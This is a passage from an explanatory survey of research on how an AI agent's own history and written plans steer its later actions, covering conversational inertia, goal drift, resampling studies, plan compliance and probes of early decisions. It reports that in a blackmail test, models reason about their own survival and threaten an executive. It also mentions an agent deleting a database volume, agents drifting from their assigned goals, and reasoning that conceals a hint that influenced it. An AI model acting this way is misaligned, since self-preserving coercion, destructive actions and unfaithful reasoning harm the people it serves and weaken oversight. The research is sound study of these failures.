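Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, looked for signs of imitation inside the model by measuring how much attention it gives to each earlier token. When an agent writes the tenth token of a new reply, for example, it attends unusually strongly to tokens near the tenth position in its previous replies. This matching of positions shows up as diagonal stripes on a chart of attention.

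As the conversation grew, the share of attention going to the agent's own replies rose steadily, while the share going to the user's messages stayed about the same and the instructions at the start received less. Wan and colleagues call the resulting tendency to imitate earlier replies *conversational inertia*.

Attention to a passage doesn't prove that the passage determined the action, so the behavioural tests matter more. In one test, an agent had to get through a maze, and each observation gave its position, the goal's position and any walls beside it. Every attempt began at the same place with the same task, and only the four moves already on record differed. In one version they were left, left, up, up, a direct route to the current position, and in the other they were right, left, right, left.

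The pointless loop had a lasting effect on the agent's performance. An agent that could see only its last six rounds (a round is one observation and one reply) reached the goal in 2 of 64 attempts after the bad opening. The four recorded moves dropped out of view almost at once, but the agent's visible history then consisted of moves it had made under their influence. When the researchers periodically cleared nearly all the history, the agent succeeded in 21 of 64 attempts.

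The main remedy also compares actions in identical situations. At each step, Wan and colleagues asked the model for two actions, one based on the full history and one based on only the recent part. They carried out the full-history action and repeated the process from the resulting situation. They kept the pairs in which the two actions differed, 1,000 from each of eight games and simulated tasks, and trained the model to prefer the action it had chosen with less history. They did not tell the model which action was better. The training adjusted about 0.4 per cent of the model's parameters.

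They also tested a remedy that needs no training, called Clip. It lets the history grow to twelve rounds and then cuts it back to the latest one. The average scores out of 100 across the eight environments were:

| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Clip | Clip after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | not trained |

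Agents usually performed better when given less of their own history. The gains were largest for Qwen3-8B, which also had the strongest inertia. In a crafting game, Qwen3-8B repeated its previous action 28 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for Llama. Training reduced the diagonal attention by more than a tenth, a larger reduction than for attention to earlier replies in general.

That fits the imitation explanation, but Wan and colleagues say they have not shown that diagonal attention causes the poor performance. Shortening the history also removes irrelevant text and stale observations, which could hurt performance for other reasons. The maze result is better evidence for momentum, because both versions had the same amount of history and differed only in what the agent had apparently been doing.

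### Drifting away from a goal

An agent on a long job may face pressure to change its goal, whereas the goal of a sum or a maze stays fixed. Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied this in *Technical Report* (2025) by having language models manage a fictional investment fund. The instructions gave each agent a goal, such as maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The researchers divided the stocks so that serving one goal meant neglecting the other.

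The agent then received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but didn't order it to change. For example, an agent told to cut emissions might hear from a pension trustee worried about returns. The researchers call any resulting departure from the assigned goal *goal drift*. Their main score is the share of the budget a model invests in line with its goal without pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. If an agent invests 80 per cent in line with its goal without pressure and 60 per cent with it, its drift score is 0.2.

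The four models tested had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when given a plain statement of the profit goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when given the emissions goal. Telling the models to pursue their "one and only goal" substantially reduced drift in every case.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to the other. Longer temporary phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the steadiest of the four, never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell old ones after the longest phases. All the models had more trouble undoing earlier investments than avoiding new bad ones.

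This pattern suggests that momentum can keep an agent on task as well as pull it away. Under pressure alone, an agent that has been buying profitable stocks can keep to its goal by repeating what it did last quarter. When the temporary phase ends and the agent needs to change course, the same tendency makes it go wrong. An observer therefore can't tell from a record of steady good behaviour whether the agent is following its goal or repeating its past actions.

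Arike and colleagues tried to find out what caused the drift. They first replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift was generally much lower, so distance from the original instructions explained little of it. In a second experiment, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. The agent drifted more as it saw more of these replies, and the models that had drifted most before tended to drift most again.

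The researchers call the second result "only suggestive evidence" for pattern-matching, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The drift score is also a flawed measure here, because an agent that copies nonsense can't buy any stocks and so scores high without having adopted a different goal. The experiment shows that a bad record can disrupt an agent, but it is weaker evidence that a record of pursuing one goal makes the agent keep pursuing it.

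### Taking over another agent's work

A cleaner test is to have one model continue a job that another model has already taken off course. If a single agent told to maximise profit buys a low-emission stock at step 12 and another at step 13, the first purchase may have led to the second, or weak adherence to the goal may have led to both. Having a different model continue from the transcript separates these explanations, because that model had no part in the earlier purchases.

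Arike and colleagues tried a small version of this by swapping transcripts between the best and worst models they tested. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's transcripts, and Sonnet bought the wrong stocks for the first time when it continued GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, built a fuller study on the same investment fund. They measured drift from the money invested at each step:

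$$GD_t=0.5-0.5\left(\frac{\text{money in line with the goal}-\text{money against it}}{\text{total money}}\right).$$

An agent scores 0 if its whole portfolio is in the right stocks, 1 if it is all in the wrong stocks, and 0.5 if it is split evenly between them. Unlike Arike and colleagues' main score, this one returns to 0 if the agent corrects its portfolio.

Over 30 steps of pressure, the newer models all showed little or no drift, while the older GPT-4o-mini did drift. The researchers then took one of GPT-4o-mini's drifting runs and had each newer model continue it for ten steps, with the same profit goal and the same kind of pressure.

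Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Versions that reasoned before acting resisted better, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on still often named the right goal and then failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

The models that failed followed the example of the inherited run instead of their instructions, as the momentum view predicts. But models with different training behaved differently after the same run, so the text alone can't explain the outcome. Something in GPT-5.1's training was enough to keep it following its instructions after thirty steps of bad example.

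Besides a pattern of past replies, the borrowed run gave the new model a portfolio full of low-emission stocks and messages praising the fund's change of direction. To correct course, the model had to sell those stocks, while a model starting fresh only had to buy well. The test also used a single run by GPT-4o-mini, so another run might have had a stronger or weaker effect.

The agents also had trouble selling when they had to switch goals. The newer models took over from a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had spent 32 steps reducing emissions and ten more failing to return to profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old ones. In a run that didn't use another model's transcript, Qwen3-235B correctly stated that profit was now its only goal and identified two holdings as "prime candidates for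 sale". It then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell, although its instructions told it to use the whole portfolio.

The agent's goal determined what it did with new money, but its earlier decisions stayed in place by default, so it would be misleading to say the agent had forgotten its goal. Anyone trying to predict such an agent would benefit from asking which of its past actions it would have to reverse.

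Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own histories. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers edited its original instructions to make cutting emissions the goal, without announcing the change in later messages. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept seeking profit. With reasoning, Sonnet usually noticed the change. In one run it wrote "OH NO! I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" and decided to sell its high-emission stocks at once. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably.

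Gemini 2.5 Flash followed GPT-4o-mini's bad example but readily abandoned its own earlier behavior. This counts against the idea, which the researchers had considered, that models are especially likely to keep following text they wrote themselves. The comparison isn't exact, since one experiment involved existing drift and the other a change of instructions.

How a model resolves a direct conflict between two orders is a poor guide to how it will respond to a long history. To test whether some models drift because they give too little weight to their original instructions, the researchers placed a contradictory goal in a user message straight after those instructions. The two GPT-5 models always followed the original instructions. Qwen3-235B followed them next most often, though it was among the models most prone to drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user.

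In a hospital version of the experiment, the pull was much weaker. Agents had to order an emergency-room queue with insured patients first, while under pressure from deaths and complaints to put the sickest first. When agents took over from a GPT-4o-mini run under that pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund, but the hospital runs also differed in length and in the values at stake. The pull may also have been weaker because earlier mistakes no longer affect the queue once the patients leave it, whereas a stock stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it.

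Menon and colleagues ran these experiments between December 2025 and February 2026, so the results for particular models may already be out of date. The method will probably stay useful for longer. An agent that passes a test from a clean start may still fail when it picks up a job that has already gone wrong.

### Why long texts stay on topic

If the content of the history pulls on the next token, a longer history on one subject should make a change of subject less likely. *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2025) proves a version of this for a very small transformer that has one layer of attention and can only choose among tokens already in its input.

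In this analysis, a topic is defined by which tokens take priority over others when the model chooses the next one. Suppose a model has learned two topics and receives a text from the first. It can change topic only if some lower-priority token appears more often in the text than each of the top-priority ones. If the tokens arrive at random, and each top-priority token is more common on average than any lower-priority one, the chance of a topic change approaches zero as the text grows.

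The reason is the same as for opinion polls, where small samples put the wrong candidate ahead much more often than large ones do. If the top-priority token makes up 30 per cent of a text on average and a rival makes up 20 per cent, the rival will outnumber it about one time in four in a text of ten tokens, but less than one time in a thousand in a text of 500.

Four large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, were given the opening words of 100 scientific papers to continue, to see whether anything similar holds for them. Each model wrote one continuation with helpful excerpts from the same paper, and another with excerpts from an unrelated paper added. The two continuations became more alike as the opening grew from 10 to 150 words, which means the unrelated material had less effect.

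This result is modest because it relies on text similarity, which is only a stand-in for whether the topic changed, and because a longer opening also makes it clearer which excerpts are relevant. Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez conclude only that longer prompts do not noticeably increase topic changes in these models, whereas they say human conversation tends to wander more as it goes on.

This result is compatible with the goal-drift experiments, even though long runs there made agents less faithful to their instructions. Both results fit a model that becomes more settled in whatever most of its context is about. The instructions take up a few lines of that context, while the record of what the agent has been doing may fill fifty pages.

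### When following the history makes sense

What looks like momentum could instead be the model inferring what its user wants. An agent's history is evidence about its task, and a sensible agent should use it. A new fund manager who found thirty quarters of green investments, along with letters praising them, might reasonably wonder whether the written mandate was out of date.

Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini drifted noticeably from its goal after taking over, but followed it consistently when they added one line explicitly instructing it to also sell existing investments that were no longer the best. So at least part of its apparent drift was a reasonable reading of unclear instructions.

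History also helps when an agent needs to remember what it has done, such as which cupboards it has already searched. Wan and colleagues ran 50 household tasks 16 times each, comparing Clip, which allows up to twelve rounds of history, with a fixed limit of six. Success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points on ten tasks, and Clip did better on nine of them. GPT-4o-mini did better on household and shopping tasks with its full history than with only the last six rounds.

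But the inference reading explains some results poorly, because a good reasoner would have treated the history as a warning. In the adding task, the model had the rule and the dictionary in front of it, and fifty wrong totals were no good reason to think that 12 and -5 made anything other than 7. In the maze, the agent could already see the goal, so stepping right and left gave it no new information about where the goal was.

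Even where the history is informative, an agent can give it too much weight. As an illustration, suppose the instructions make it 1,000 times likelier that the client wants profit than low emissions. Suppose also that each past green purchase would be 1.5 times as likely if the client wanted low emissions. An agent that treats thirty such purchases as independent evidence arrives at these odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{low emissions}\mid\text{history})}{P(\text{profit}\mid\text{history})}=\frac{1}{1000}\times1.5^{30}\approx190.$$

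The agent is now almost certain that the client wants low emissions. But if it made those thirty purchases itself, after reading the same instructions and emails, they contain no new information about the client, and the agent has counted its own opinion thirty times. Real approval in the client's replies, however, would be new evidence.

A model could go wrong in this way while doing something close to sensible inference at every step. History should matter under both momentum and inference, so showing that it matters does little to distinguish them. A more useful test is whether the agent can tell informative history from uninformative history. The maze and the wrong sums suggest that many models do this badly, though the Qwen3 reasoning models' steady totals suggest that some do it better.

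### Can accumulated text strengthen a plan?

An agent's own text might also help it to plan. Blondel and colleagues' work implies that an ideal next-token predictor takes whole continuations into account, but experiments on real models mostly find planning over short distances. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) proposes that this gap arises because text written by people is slightly unfamiliar to models, since it differs from the text they produce themselves.

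They describe the model as weighing possible continuations $s$ of a prompt $I$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(s\mid I)\propto P(I\mid s)\,P(s).$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability the model gives a continuation before taking the prompt into account, and $P(I\mid s)$ is how well the continuation fits the prompt. With a human-written prompt, the model's estimate of fit is uncertain, so its output depends more on $P(s)$ and may start badly. As the model adds its own more familiar text, the estimate becomes more certain, and its plan changes and then settles. An early plan would predict later words poorly because the model revises it as it writes.

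Yan and colleagues asked two small open models to guess the heights of randomly chosen British adults, 60 guesses in a row. At each comma, they used the model's activations to predict the third number after it. The predictions improved as the list grew. Late in the list, the activations accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in that number for Llama 3.1-8B, and close to 100 per cent for Qwen 2.5-7B. The researchers take this as a sign that planning grows stronger as a model's own text accumulates.

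The momentum view predicts the same improvement. The researchers had the models always choose the likeliest next token, and a model doing that can easily fall into a repeating pattern. If it settles into writing 172, 168, 175 over and over, the third number ahead can be predicted very well from its activations, even if it has no plan. As with Hanna and Ameisen's counting example, only an experiment that changes the activations could show whether they hold a plan.

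In a second experiment, the models saw 64 random numbers drawn around a fixed average and had to continue the list. Their first numbers were often too low, but later ones moved towards the correct average. The researchers then restarted each model with only the 64 numbers it had written. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged -1.9 after the original random numbers and 9.4 after its own.

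That fits the account, but Llama did not always benefit from its own numbers, which made its first answer slightly worse when the true average was -30. Qwen showed no statistically reliable difference at any of the seven averages tested. A stronger test would give each model two equally regular lists, one it wrote and one another model wrote. The model should look further ahead after its own list if familiar text strengthens planning, but equally far after both if regularity alone makes the next numbers predictable.

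## Whether a written plan steers what follows

If an agent's history influences its next action, a plan in that history should too, as the forum commenter who defended written plans argued. Researchers have measured this influence by restarting models from chosen points in their reasoning, changing their plans, and giving them reasoning written for a different situation.

### Restarting from a chosen sentence

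A model picks its tokens partly at random, so a transcript shows only one of the many texts it might have written. An experimenter can see more of them by resampling, which means cutting the transcript at some point, letting the model continue from there many times, and counting how the continuations end.

Suppose a model is solving a maths problem whose answer is 19, and halfway through it writes "Let me check this by converting to decimal." To find out whether that sentence mattered, the experimenter can do the following:

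1. Cut the transcript just after the sentence and let the model finish 100 times. Say 85 runs end in 19.
2. Cut it just before the sentence and let the model finish 100 times, so that it has to write something new there. Say 46 runs end in 19.
3. Set aside the runs from step 2 in which the new sentence means the same as the old one. If there are 40 of these and 34 of them end in 19, the remaining 60 runs contain only 12 correct answers, or 20 per cent.

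The sentence therefore raises the chance of a correct answer from 20 to 85 per cent. Without step 3, the starting figure would appear to be 46 per cent, because many of the runs counted as lacking the sentence actually contained it.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, turn this comparison into a single number, which also works when there are many possible answers:

$$\text{importance}(S)=\sum_a p'(a)\,\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}.$$

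Here $p(a)$ is the share of runs that end in answer $a$ after sentence $S$, and $p'(a)$ is the share after a replacement sentence with a different meaning. The result is zero if the sentence makes no difference. In the example, the result is about 1.05 when all wrong answers are counted as one outcome.

### Single tokens that change the answer

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for points where a single token decides between outcomes that were still open. They studied the output of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. They went through one answer to each question token by token. At each position they tried up to ten alternative tokens that had at least a 5 per cent chance of appearing, and let the model continue 30 times from each. This used about a million tokens per answer, so they analysed only 30 questions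 from each of seven tasks.

One question required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Early in the answer, the model was most likely to end up naming the correct actress, Robin Tunney. Later it could have written either "Robin" or "Mia", and it wrote "Mia". From then on, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. The model then credited her with a film she was not in.

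Bigelow and colleagues call such a position a forking token. Some forks were in less obvious places. In one maths problem, the likeliest final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by". The share of answers with at least one sudden change in the likely outcome varied widely:

| Task | Answers with a sudden change |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
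| Multiple-choice exam questions | 43% |
| Questions that link several facts | 32% |
| Multiple-choice maths | 30% |
| Maths word problems | 27% |
| Writing a story with one of two given endings | 7% |
| Tracking coin flips | 0% |

Where there was no sudden change, the model usually favoured one answer from start to finish, so in most of these tasks no single token decided the typical answer. But the model could often have drawn a different token that would have strongly shifted the outcome. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance of generating a whole answer without drawing any such token. It averaged between 13 and 33 per cent across the tasks, and was 20 per cent for the coin flips.

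One suggestion is that people usually plan what they will say, while language models may decide as they go. Someone who means to say that Billy woke up in a hotel but says "hole" by mistake will correct the word, whereas a language model that writes "hole" might continue with a story about a hole.

The forks show that GPT-3.5 had not settled its final answer before it reached them. They are weaker evidence that it had planned nothing, since a person who can't remember which of two actresses was born in 1972 is also undecided until they commit to a name. The Mia Sara answer supports both sides of the forum argument, because GPT-3.5 picked the name by chance, but the rest of the text, including an invented film credit, followed from it.

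### Plans matter more than calculations

Newer models write long passages of reasoning before they answer, and often go back to correct themselves. Bogdan and colleagues studied one of these, a 14-billion-parameter open model from DeepSeek. They chose ten hard maths problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers restarted the model 100 times at each sentence.

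They also had another model label each sentence by what it did. Calculations made up about a third of the sentences, while plans and expressions of doubt (such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier") made up about 15 per cent each. Yet plans and doubts changed the final answer most, ahead of calculations and recalled facts. A smaller model built on Llama gave the same ranking.

An older method gives a different ranking. It interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. Calculations rank highest by this method because the model can't state a result before working it out. But the plan had often already made the calculation almost certain to happen, and the method doesn't measure that effect.

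One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was initially heading towards 20, counting four binary digits for each base-16 digit. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 110, without a leading zero. The chance of a correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal and then to binary but had not yet calculated anything. The model never answered correctly when forced to answer at that point. When allowed to continue, it calculated 19, compared this with 20, rechecked its arithmetic and traced the difference to the leading zero.

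Here a written plan steered the text as the forum commenter predicted. But Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved only some of the time, so a single sentence could make a large difference to the result. No sentence can matter much by this measure if the model solves the problem every time.

### Plans that come back after deletion

Deleting a sentence doesn't always remove the idea, since the model may write it again a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea was absent from all the remaining reasoning. They define a sentence's *resilience* as the number of attempts this takes.

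Macar and colleagues used a test in which a model works as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. They collected 20 passages of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four open models. Sentences that gave a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", took one to four attempts to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on the outcome, with importance scores of about 0.001 to 0.003. Fully removing the idea in a sentence that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive to threaten exposure, had more effect. They report that the critical planning sentences were also hard to remove.

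In this test, a model's description of its method was a better guide to its next action than its description of its motives. This is another reason to be cautious about the PocketOS agent's confession.

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Handwritten sentences had little effect on the final decision, but sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether. It seems easy for a model to ignore or overwrite a sentence that doesn't fit the surrounding text. Experiments that edit a plan by hand may therefore underestimate the influence of plans.

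### How often agents follow their plans

Coding agents often receive a plan in their instructions. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in real software projects. Its standard plan has four steps: read the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and check the fix. The researchers removed the plan, deleted steps, added steps, changed the order, or repeated the plan every five actions. They scored each run with

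$$\text{compliance}=(\text{coverage}\times\text{order}\times\text{fidelity})^{1/3}.$$

Coverage is the share of planned steps the agent took, order is the share it took in the right sequence, and fidelity falls if it took kinds of steps that were not in the plan. An agent that reads the code, changes it and stops scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, or about 0.63 overall. These were the average scores on bugs that the agents fixed:

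| Model | No test-writing step | Fix before test | Extra tests of old features | Plan repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

An agent can score well by doing what it would have done anyway. Devstral-small, a coding model from the French company Mistral, went through most of the standard steps even without a plan. When the plan left out the reproducing test, the model often still wrote one, and when the plan put the fix before the test, the model tended to write the test first. GPT-5 mini also kept to much of the usual routine without a plan. This looks like a trained habit, and researchers who tested only the standard plan could easily have mistaken it for following the plan.

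The plan still affected agents that didn't follow it closely. DeepSeek-R1 complied least with the standard plan, yet fixed far fewer bugs without it. Repeating the plan every five actions helped all four models fix more bugs, which suggests that a plan loses influence as the history grows.

Someone else had written those plans. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested plans that agents wrote themselves. The agent wrote a plan, kept it in its context and then worked one action at a time. A program checked whether the agent completed every checkable step in order, allowing for extra actions in between. Across three models, the share of runs that passed was:

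- 22 to 27 per cent on simulated household tasks
- 28 to 45 per cent on Mind2Web, a test of website use
- 12 to 25 per cent on software bugs
- 42 to 68 per cent on WebArena, another website test

Agents were less likely to keep to longer plans. On the household tasks, they followed between 37 and 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven.

These figures sound worse than they are, because missing one step counts as failing the whole plan. An agent that followed each step 80 per cent of the time, independently, would complete a six-step plan in order only 26 per cent of the time. Compliance is also hard to judge. Two people who checked 100 of the household runs agreed only modestly (0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the program's judgments matched theirs about as well. Departing from a plan may also be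 sensible, for example when an agent finds the mug on the table and no longer needs to open the cupboard.

A plan helped much more when the surrounding program enforced it than when the model could only read it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 44 per cent of the household tasks without a plan and 48 per cent with one in its context. When Oota and colleagues had a program break each task into subgoals and hand them out in order, the same model completed 84 per cent.

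### Swapping one line of reasoning for another

Removing a plan also shortens the context and moves everything after it, as *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) points out, so a change in behaviour may have little to do with the plan's content. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) is the clearest recent test of whether an agent's written reasoning causes its action. It avoids much of this problem by swapping reasoning between two almost identical situations.

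The agent had to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching locked ones. The researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked. They let the model reason about each version separately, then swapped the two pieces of reasoning and recorded the model's next command in each version.

Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it used its own reasoning. When given the reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, almost as many as when the file was unlocked (45). The same swap increased Qwen3.5-9B's moves of the locked file from 0 to 41 of 104 pairs. In these cases, both agents had the correct fact in their context but acted on reasoning that contradicted it. Changing the history but not the reasoning affected whether the agent moved the file in at most two pairs.

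The content of the reasoning mattered, not just its length. On a separate set of saved situations, 49 per cent of Qwen3-8B's commands to move or delete a file broke the locking rule when the model had no reasoning. The figure was 47 per cent with a row of dots as long as its usual reasoning, and 6 per cent with its own reasoning.

The conclusion of the reasoning seems to matter most. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the sentences that stated whether the file was locked, the agent's choice changed in just one pair. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes the opposite edit in models that navigate from images, which kept the description of the scene and reversed only the conclusion, for example from right to left. This harmed navigation almost as much as replacing the reasoning with a fixed text.

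These effects are much larger than those of the handwritten sentences in the blackmail test. This is probably because the same model had written the swapped reasoning for a nearly identical situation, so it fitted the context. The researchers also replaced the whole passage, whereas inserting a single sentence leaves the surrounding text in place to influence what the model writes next.

When an event had changed the file's lock since the start, Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, but the swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B. Both models come from the same developer, and the task is small.

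The experiment also showed how an old note can turn into momentum. In some runs, an earlier note correctly listed a file as unlocked, and then an event locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases when it could see its notes, but in only 10 when the researchers had removed them. A written plan can cause the same kind of error if circumstances change and nobody rechecks it.

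### Reasoning written after the decision

In ordinary use, the model may still decide first and reason afterwards. Swapping in different reasoning shows that text can override a decision, but not that the decision normally comes from the text.

There is good evidence that models sometimes decide what to do before they write out their reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would use a tool. In some cases the probe succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. Steering the activations reversed the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the model often went on to justify the new choice in its reasoning instead of resisting it.

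*Why2Speak* (2026) found a different pattern in a model that chooses between acting and abstaining. Probes scored between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is hardly better than a prediction from the text alone. They reached 0.976 only at the end, which proves little because the model may have written its decision down by then. The low earlier scores are better evidence of when the model decides, although a probe can miss a decision that is there.

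The difficulty of the question may explain part of the disagreement. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mostly required recall, probes could detect the final answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. On hard science questions with several steps, the models seemed to work out the answer as they wrote. Stopping a model once the probe's confidence was high cut token use by up to 80 per cent on the easy questions but only up to 30 per cent on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. This fits the limits Xu and colleagues found on how far a model can look ahead without writing.

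Early probe results can also mislead. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found that a probe may detect the candidate answer the model is about to mention rather than its final answer. For example, if a model is about to write "it could be B, but", the probe may report B. In one other combination of model and task, the probe mainly detected the final answer.

Reasoning can also cause an answer while leaving out something that influenced the reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model exam questions with a misleading hint, such as that a professor thinks the answer is B. They picked out reasoning that ended in B without mentioning the professor, added it one sentence at a time to a prompt without the hint, and had the model continue 100 times from each point. The chance of B usually rose gradually as they added sentences, which suggests that the hint had influenced the reasoning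 along the way and not only the final answer. The model also wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often when it had a hint, so it seems to have questioned itself less. Macar and colleagues call this *nudged reasoning*. Someone reading it would see steps that did lead the model to B, but not that the hint had influenced them.

### Does a plan that works amount to intent?

A plan's effect on later actions doesn't depend on where the plan came from, so the forum sceptic's point that a model also generates its plans token by token doesn't settle whether those plans steer what it does. A hiker who chooses between two summits by tossing a coin still has a destination, and that choice explains which path she takes and what she packs. Similarly, even if chance determines which plan a model writes, the plan may determine what the model does next.

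However, people usually also expect someone with an intention to notice when a plan no longer fits the facts. The agents in the swapping experiment acted on conclusions written for another situation, even though the correct fact was in their context. They followed the reasoning without testing it against the goal it was meant to serve. A person can also follow the wrong list without noticing, so this doesn't rule out intent. But it does mean that a plan can control an agent even when little else in the agent supports it.

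If a model keeps rewriting a plan after researchers delete it, that is better evidence of something like intent, because the deleted text can't be the plan's only source. The plan may come from a disposition learned in training or from the rest of the context. In the blackmail test, the emails contain nearly everything the model needs to make a threat, so the plan might keep returning for that reason alone. To separate the two explanations, researchers could change the emails and see whether the plan still returns.

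The PocketOS deletion would be a good case for resampling. Anyone with the full session log and access to the same model could restart the session 100 times from just before the agent first mentioned deleting the volume. If 95 restarts led to a deletion, the outcome was already very likely before the agent mentioned it. If only five did, the deletion was an unlikely outcome, and a small change in wording might have saved the database. Even 95 deletions wouldn't show whether the model had represented the deletion internally or whether the earlier text merely made that command likely.

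## Rhymes and small programs: a large model that plans and a small one that often improvises

The best-known experiment that looked for a plan inside a model, and not in its text, used a rhyme about a carrot.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

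A model that improvises would look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, while one that plans would choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads to it. The researchers expected improvisation and had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

### Tracing "rabbit" back to the line break

A single unit in a neural network usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate parts of Haiku using 30 million features. Few of these features are active at any moment, and many represent a recognisable concept. For each prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how features raised or lowered the activity of others on the way to the output.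 Because the graph describes the imitation rather than Haiku, they used it to form hypotheses, which they tested by changing activations in Haiku itself.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, although the researchers had expected it to show sound and meaning coming together at the end of that line. Before the model wrote "His", features active at "it" switched on features for words with the same ending sound, and those switched on features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features seem to be the ordinary ones for that word, much like those active when Haiku reads about rabbits.

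### Changing the planned word

The researchers then fixed the second line as far as "His hunger was like a starving" and changed features at the line break. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these as the likeliest endings:

| Change at the line break | Likeliest endings |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% |
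| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme and inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% |

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", "habit" took its place. When they suppressed both words, no ending was more than 7 per cent likely. When they suppressed the rhyme, the remaining endings were animals that could be starving but don't rhyme, so the model seems to handle sound and meaning partly separately.

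The researchers also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one position after another. The ending changed only when they did this at the line break.

Next, they let Haiku rewrite the whole second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", one version ended in "the meadow's verdant green" and the other in "a lone white rabbit". One line listed as a success ends in "a timid hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

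### Why the middle of the line matters

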